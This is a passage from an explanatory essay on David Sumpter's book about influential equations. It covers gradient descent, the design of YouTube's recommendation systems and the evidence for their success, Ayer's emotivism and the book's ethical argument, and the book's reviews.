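This is positive, so the weight should increase. With a step size of 0.05, it rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the squared error to 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero. With a step size of 0.25, the weight would instead jump from 1 to 5, where the error is just as large in the other direction, and then back to 1.

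The reward equation is a special case of gradient descent. If $Q$ is a prediction of the next reward $R$, the squared error is $(R-Q)^2$, and a gradient descent step of size $\alpha/2$ changes $Q$ to $Q + \alpha(R-Q)$, which is the reward equation rearranged.

A real network repeats the calculation for every weight, using the average error over many examples. 3Blue1Brown compares this to a ball rolling downhill and warns that the valley it reaches may not be the lowest.

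### YouTube's two networks

Sumpter's main example of the learning equation is YouTube. In *The Big Issue* he describes a "funnel" that takes in data about users and videos and predicts how long someone will watch. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that splits the job between two networks.

The first network selects a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the network condenses a user's viewing, searches, location and demographic details into a list of numbers. Each video has its own list, and the system picks the videos whose lists best match the user's. The engineers trained this network to predict what a user would watch next.

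The second network ranks the candidates by expected watch time, using hundreds of facts about the video and the user's history with similar ones. The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish.

The ranking method is a form of logistic regression, which is also the basis of the betting equation. In training, each clicked video is weighted by the time the user watched it, and each ignored video has a weight of one. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing. The network learns odds of 100 to 980, or 0.102, which is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing. The engineers therefore minimised a different error from the squared error in Sumpter's formula, although the downhill steps work in the same way.

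### The evidence for YouTube's success

Sumpter calls the funnel's success "astounding". As evidence, he writes that 18- to 49-year-olds spent 74% more time on YouTube in 2015, that by 2019 the site had 20 times as many views as before the project, and that 70% of those views came from recommendations.

The 74% appears in Think with Google's *The Latest Video Trends*, a sheet for advertisers. It comes from a study that Google commissioned from the ratings company Nielsen, and it compares November 2015 with November 2014 in the United States only. It measures viewing time, as Sumpter says, but doesn't show what caused the increase. An earlier analysis by Nielsen (2015), also for Google, found that the same age group's time on YouTube had already risen 44% between December 2013 and December 2014, before YouTube began using the technology of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in 2015.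 Phones are another likely cause. In a talk reported by Cablefax, YouTube's chief business officer, Robert Kyncl, named mobile viewing as the largest source of growth among 18- to 34-year-olds. The faster growth in 2015 fits Sumpter's story, but much of that growth would probably have happened without Google Brain's technology.

The twentyfold figure seems to date from 2017, when the time people spent watching videos on YouTube's home page was 20 times what it had been three years earlier. The figure measures watch time, not views, and covers only the home page. Some of those viewers may previously have found their videos by searching.

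The 70% also refers to watch time. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) attributes it to Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, speaking at a trade show. CBS News' *CES* (2018) gives his figure as more than 75%. The share of views could be quite different. If half of all views came from recommendations and lasted 14 minutes each, and the other half lasted 6, recommendations would account for 70% of the time but 50% of the views.

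Sumpter concludes that people who click on suggested videos are "sadly misguided" if they think they are exploring their own interests, and that YouTube has become television scheduled by AI. The figures can't establish that, even if they are all correct. Television shows everyone the same programme, whereas YouTube's suggestions depend on what each user has already watched. To find out how much the suggestions change what people watch, YouTube would have to withhold them from a random group of users. Even then, whether the suggestions manipulate people wrongly would remain a moral question.

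### How YouTube recommends videos now

YouTube does run randomised tests, but mostly to compare one version of its system with another. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test and describes a new way to select candidate videos. Each video gets a short sequence of code words, computed from its text, images and sound and from which videos people tend to watch together. A language model from Google's Gemini family takes the user's history as input and generates the code of a video to recommend, one code word at a time, much as it would generate a sentence.

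Adding this model's suggestions raised views of long videos by 0.80% and of YouTube's short videos (Shorts) by 0.39%, compared with giving the best existing model the same number of extra slots. These figures are much better evidence of cause than Sumpter's. They are also much smaller, because the comparison is with a system that was already good.

The new model also recommends a wider range of videos. In the comparison by He and colleagues, 95% of its recommendations were spread over 2.6 times as many different videos as the older model's for long videos, and 13 times as many for Shorts. This counts against the idea that such systems can only promote what is already popular.

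YouTube can also limit what the model generates. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) restricted the model to 20 million recent videos by ruling out, at each step, any code word that couldn't lead to one of them. This applies Sumpter's "If … then …" inside a neural network.

A system that learns from past viewing may favour what a user already knows. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction that YouTube has launched. In live tests, it reduced the share of time spent on familiar content and increased the share spent on new content, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly.

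*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking network that estimates $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the long-term value of showing videos in order $a$ to a user in situation $s$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$. This in effect merges Sumpter's reward and learning equations. YouTube no longer needs a separate running score for each item, because the network can estimate the value of a combination it has never tried. *TokenMinds* (2026) adds another Gemini-based model, which gives the ranking networks a summary of each user's viewing and searches.

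### What the learning equation leaves out

The learning equation takes the target $y$ as given, but the choice of target can matter more than the formula. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the drop because it thought watch time was a better sign of value. It later asked viewers to rate videos, and counted as "valued" only the time spent on videos with four or five stars. Gradient descent would work with any of these targets. For the current ranking system, engineers have around 100 signals and combinations of signals to consider.

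The formula also leaves out the training data. He and colleagues trained four networks of the same design for the same final task. One started from random weights, and another from a Gemini model that they had trained further on viewing histories and video descriptions. The first network included the correct next video among its ten suggestions in 19% of cases, and the second did so in 28%.

The formula describes how weights change, not what the trained network will be able to do. At a conference in September 2026, Wang and colleagues presented a system in which Gemini models do much of the work of YouTube's machine-learning engineers. The models analyse user data, rewrite the ranking network's code and select changes for live tests. People supply the initial research idea and review the results. On average, the improvements beat 64% of the team's manual launches over six months on a YouTube-wide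 measure, though most of the gains were below 0.1%. In one successful change, the system altered the update rule itself, replacing one variant of gradient descent with another that sets the step size for each weight differently.

Gradient descent produced both of the Gemini models that the team compared, but the larger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at improving the ranking network's training. Their average scores were −0.84 and 0.85 on a standardised scale where lower is better. When the researchers withheld the record of past experiments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score worsened to 1.05, although its weights had not changed. A reader would not expect these differences from the gradient descent formula, $-d(y-y_\theta)^2/d\theta$.

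## The morality of using the equations, and the book's reception

Sumpter ends his book with choices that, like the target for gradient descent, no formula can make. According to Mann, the tension between interesting mathematics and the ethics of applying it grows through the later chapters, and the last pages discuss how TEN should use its power. Put together from Mann's review and Sumpter's own articles, the argument runs as follows:

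1. The equations give power to the people who know them.
2. Those people's gains can come at the expense of others.
3. Mathematics can't tell anyone which gains are worth pursuing.
4. So mathematicians should listen to other people and use moral intuition when they choose problems, and apply full rigour when they solve them.

### Who gains and who pays

Zach, who studied philosophy, writes in his Goodreads review that a few large technology companies hold much of the knowledge of these equations. In notes on the same page, Selonke compares algorithms to nuclear bombs, which don't choose their victims.

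Sumpter's example of a gain at others' expense is the gambler's edge, which small punters pay for. Suppose punters stake £100,000 with a bookmaker that keeps 3% of it, or £3,000. A professional stakes £10,000 of this and makes a profit of £140. The other punters therefore lose £3,140 on their £90,000, which is £440 more than 3% of their stakes. This assumes that the bookmaker protects its 3%, for example by offering everyone slightly worse odds. If it doesn't, it pays the professional out of its own profit, and Sumpter's point doesn't hold.

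In his Uppsala column, Sumpter writes that mathematics can't put a numerical value on a person's life. He is right that no equation produces such a value, but decisions about safety still imply one. Suppose a government spends £2 million on a junction to prevent one death and refuses to spend £1 million on a crossing that would also prevent one. Arithmetic shows that these decisions are inconsistent and that the £2 million would have paid for two such crossings, but not how much the government ought to spend.

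Sumpter concludes from this, in words Mann quotes, that mathematicians should be "soft when we define our problems and brutally hard when we solve them". The two stages are hard to keep apart. For example, a betting company might ask a mathematician to find which of its 1,000 customers are gambling more than they can afford. If 50 are, a strict cut-off might flag 30 of them and 20 other customers, while a looser one might flag 45 of them and 200 others. A flagged customer would then be in trouble 60% of the time under the strict rule and 18% under the loose one. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss someone in trouble compared with bothering someone who isn't, so the mathematician has to be soft again while solving the problem.

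### Ayer on what moral claims mean

Zach and other Goodreads reviewers report that Sumpter turns to the British philosopher A. J. Ayer for the philosophy behind this. Ayer wrote *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) at 24, and the book made him the leading English representative of logical positivism, a movement that began in Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition, as in mathematics, or if observation can count for or against it, as in science.

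Sumpter's division into data, model and nonsense resembles this, although the categories don't match exactly. Sumpter counts the idea that a shaking plane will crash as a model, but for Ayer it would be an ordinary statement that observation can check.

Moral claims fit neither of Ayer's groups. *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010) summarises his best-known example, in which "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" only expresses the speaker's disapproval. In his chapter on ethics, Ayer compares it to a tone of horror or special exclamation marks. On this view, called emotivism, "Stealing money is wrong" is neither true nor false. It also doesn't report the speaker's feelings, because such a report would be false if the speaker were lying.

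The first version of Ayer's test of meaning let through moral claims, which it was supposed to exclude. It counted a statement as meaningful if, together with some extra premise, it implied an observation that the premise didn't imply alone. "Thrift is a virtue" passes with the premise "If thrift is a virtue, this pen is blue", because together they imply that the pen is blue, and the premise alone does not.

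Ayer tightened the rules in the second edition by restricting which premises are allowed. The logician Alonzo Church answered in 1949 with a premise that obeys them. Let $O_1$, $O_2$ and $O_3$ be unrelated observations and $S$ any statement at all:

$$(\neg O_1 \wedge O_2) \vee (O_3 \wedge \neg S)$$

In words, either $O_1$ is false and $O_2$ is true, or $O_3$ is true and $S$ is false. If we observe $O_1$, the first option is impossible, so $O_3$ follows, and this makes the premise checkable by Ayer's rules. Now add $S$. The second option is impossible, so $O_2$ follows, and $S$ becomes checkable too. (If $O_2$ already followed from the premise alone, the denial of $S$ would pass instead.)

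Emotivism doesn't depend on the test, and Ayer said he would keep it even if his positivism failed. But it has its own difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with this argument: if John killed Jane, he did something wrong; John killed Jane; so he did something wrong. The argument looks valid, but someone who asserts only the first premise isn't disapproving of John, so on Ayer's account "wrong" seems to change meaning between the premise and the conclusion. This matters for anyone who reasons about morality with "If … then …", Sumpter's universal equation.

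Ayer called moral claims unverifiable but still cared about them. He chaired a campaign against racial discrimination in sport and was president of the Homosexual Law Reform Society. When the philosopher C. E. M. Joad accused him in 1948 of clearing the way for fascism, Ayer replied that the fascists were the ones who tried to derive values from alleged facts. Sumpter can likewise take morality seriously while placing it outside data and models.

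### Can mathematicians trust their intuitions?

Even if values are neither data nor model, it doesn't follow that people should trust their moral intuitions. Ayer observed that what seems certain to one person may seem false to another. He called a bare appeal to intuition "worthless as a test" without some way to settle such conflicts, and he thought there was no way to settle them for moral judgements.

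Zach asks what happens if his own moral intuitions are racist and sexist. Kirk similarly accuses Sumpter of "a charming belief that his own moral intuitions are universal" in his treatment of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

The best reply comes from one of Sumpter's own examples. In his Next Big Idea Club summary, he describes an experiment in which Katrin Auspurg gave people short descriptions of imaginary workers and asked whether each salary was fair. On average, both men and women thought it fair to pay a woman 92 cents for every dollar paid to a man in the same job. When asked directly, the vast majority said men and women should be paid the same. The average doesn't show which people contradicted themselves, but the contradiction was probably common. If only one respondent in ten had caused the whole gap,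 each of them would have had to think it fair to pay a woman 20 cents for every dollar paid to a man.

Data can therefore expose a prejudiced intuition by showing that it conflicts with a principle the same person holds. Ayer's theory allows for this, because he thought people could argue about morality once they shared some values. Whether a particular case fell under those values was then a matter of fact. The respondents believe that people should get equal pay for the same job, and it follows that this woman should get a dollar. Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other reflective equilibrium.

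This won't work on a consistent bigot, who rejects equal pay from the start. Ayer thought that people at this point stop arguing and resort to abuse. Sumpter can add that mathematicians should consider other people's feelings as well as their own intuitions. A team that talks to job applicants with foreign-sounding names will hear about problems its members may never have had. But this advice doesn't settle whose feelings should count most when people disagree. It is useful to mathematicians who already mean well, but it gives others little reason to change.

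### Using the equations on yourself

Sumpter advises everyone else to learn how the platforms work. In *The Big Issue* he writes that people don't need the mathematical details, but do need to know that the equations exist and affect their view of the world. They can also apply the equations to their own habits, as with his rule for quitting a Netflix series. According to the announcement of his Oxford lecture, the equations could help people manage their time, make money, take a more balanced view of their popularity and even become nicer.

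The advice about popularity has a real piece of mathematics behind it. Selonke's notes mention the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. Suppose Anna is friends with four people who don't know each other. She has four friends and they have one each, an average of 1.6. But each of the four looks at their only friend and sees someone with four. In general, if people have $\mu$ friends on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average friend has

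$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

friends, because popular people appear on many friends' lists. Here that is 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. Anna's friends really are less popular than Anna, but they would be wrong to conclude that they are unusually unpopular, since four people out of five are in the same position.

In *The Big Issue*, Sumpter offers no evidence on whether knowing this makes anyone feel better or spend less time online. A reader who watches less after trying the Netflix rule may have done so for another reason, such as running out of good series. A proper test would teach the equations to a random half of a group and compare the two halves some months later. Suppose daily viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and the lesson cuts viewing by 5 minutes. By the confidence equation, each half would need about 1,100 people for the expected effect to exceed the range of chance, and about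 2,300 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The gain in wellbeing might also be small, given how little screens mattered in the study Sumpter cited at Oxford.

There are still reasons to expect some benefit. A rule for quitting gives viewers a stopping point, which autoplay doesn't. Someone who understands that YouTube's suggestions depend on past viewing can delete their viewing history. General awareness seems less promising, since a person can know why their phone is buzzing and still pick it up.

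A more basic problem with the promise of making money is that Sumpter can't teach everyone to win at betting, though he can teach everyone to judge evidence better. An edge is worth something only while most other people don't have it. If every punter learned the betting equation, the small errors in the odds would disappear, and they would all still pay the bookmaker's margin.

### Reviews and endorsements

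Mann welcomed the ethical theme most warmly. He writes that some people consider mathematics neutral, so that mathematicians aren't to blame if their work in finance led to the crash. He answers them with a joke from Twitter, that mathematics is apolitical, which is why undergraduates learn only the differential equations that give the paths of missiles. The same equations give the path of a football, so the joke is about which uses lecturers choose to teach. That still supports Mann's conclusion that ethics belongs in the mathematics curriculum. A lecturer who explains the betting equation could ask in the same class who loses the money that a bettor with an edge wins. Mann planned to encourage his undergraduates to read the book.

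Clegg gave the book four stars, a compromise between five for the explanations and two for an aspect of how Sumpter presents them. Besides disliking the secret society, he found almost all the big examples either trivial, such as sport and games, or "morally dodgy", such as betting, share trading and manipulative advertising. He thought this conflicted with Sumpter's suggestion that people who use the equations are mostly good. One Goodreads reviewer defends the examples because Sumpter knows these industries from the inside. They also suit his moral argument, which depends on cases where someone loses. But they are poor evidence that the users are mostly good, and Clegg is right that Sumpter could have said more about the beneficial research he mentions in passing.

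On the reading site StoryGraph, a harsher reader, huntersrl, praised the mathematics but called the book elitist, because everyone except the mathematicians seemed to exist only to be manipulated. That is hard to reconcile with the ending Mann describes, in which TEN must listen to others. The two readers may be responding to different parts of the book.

Besides warning about exponents, Publishers Weekly predicted that mathematically minded readers would marvel at how many uses the equations have. It also liked the book's philosophical lessons, including one drawn from the reward equation, to concentrate on the present and not dwell on the past. That lesson fits Sumpter's Netflix rule, but when $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight of the starting value in a score takes about 69 steps to fall by half.

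The most enthusiastic comments are quotations that publishers selected to sell the book. Macmillan's page for the American edition quotes Tim Harford, presenter of the BBC radio programme *More or Less*, as saying "we just pop with delight" at books like this one. It also quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who calls the formulas "the equations of randomness, expectation, and imperfect information". The same page joins two compliments from different parts of Mann's review and leaves out his irritation with the title. The London Review Bookshop's listing for Penguin's January 2022 paperback includes the words "The international bestseller" but no sales figures.

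### What readers made of the politics

On 9 March 2026 the book had 695 ratings on Goodreads, of which 59% were four or five stars and 13% were one or two. The average was 3.65, and the confidence equation gives a range of ± 0.08. But these ratings come only from people who chose to rate the book, so the average among all readers could differ from 3.65 by much more than 0.08.

The written reviews disagree most sharply about Sumpter's criticism of Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and political commentator. According to Zach, Peterson says that liberal ideas have captured the universities, and Sumpter answers that this isn't true of fields such as sociology that have learned to use data. Zach thought this defence particularly good, and another reviewer, David, found it insightful. Evgeny Levinkov was disappointed that exposing Peterson's misuse of statistics seemed to be one of the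 book's main aims. Another reviewer objected to any discussion of "systemic racism" in a book about mathematics.

Some of the politically sensitive material is statistical, so it would be odd for Sumpter to avoid it. According to Selonke's notes, the psychologist Janet Hyde found that men and women differ very little in most personality traits and in mathematical ability, but differ more in physical aggression, attitudes to casual sex, use of pornography and interest in things rather than people. A confidence interval can show that a difference exists even when the difference is unimportant. If men scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than women on some trait, a study of 10,000 men and 10,000 women would easily detect it, but a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman only 56% of the time.

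Sumpter's answer to Peterson is weaker, because it conflicts with his own account of how mathematicians should work. If moral values guide the choice of problems, researchers can calculate every interval correctly and still choose questions with a political slant, so Peterson could accept all of sociology's figures and keep his complaint. Bakertyl, a reader who liked the book, wanted Sumpter to defend his political views with the equations, and could remember only one place where he had.
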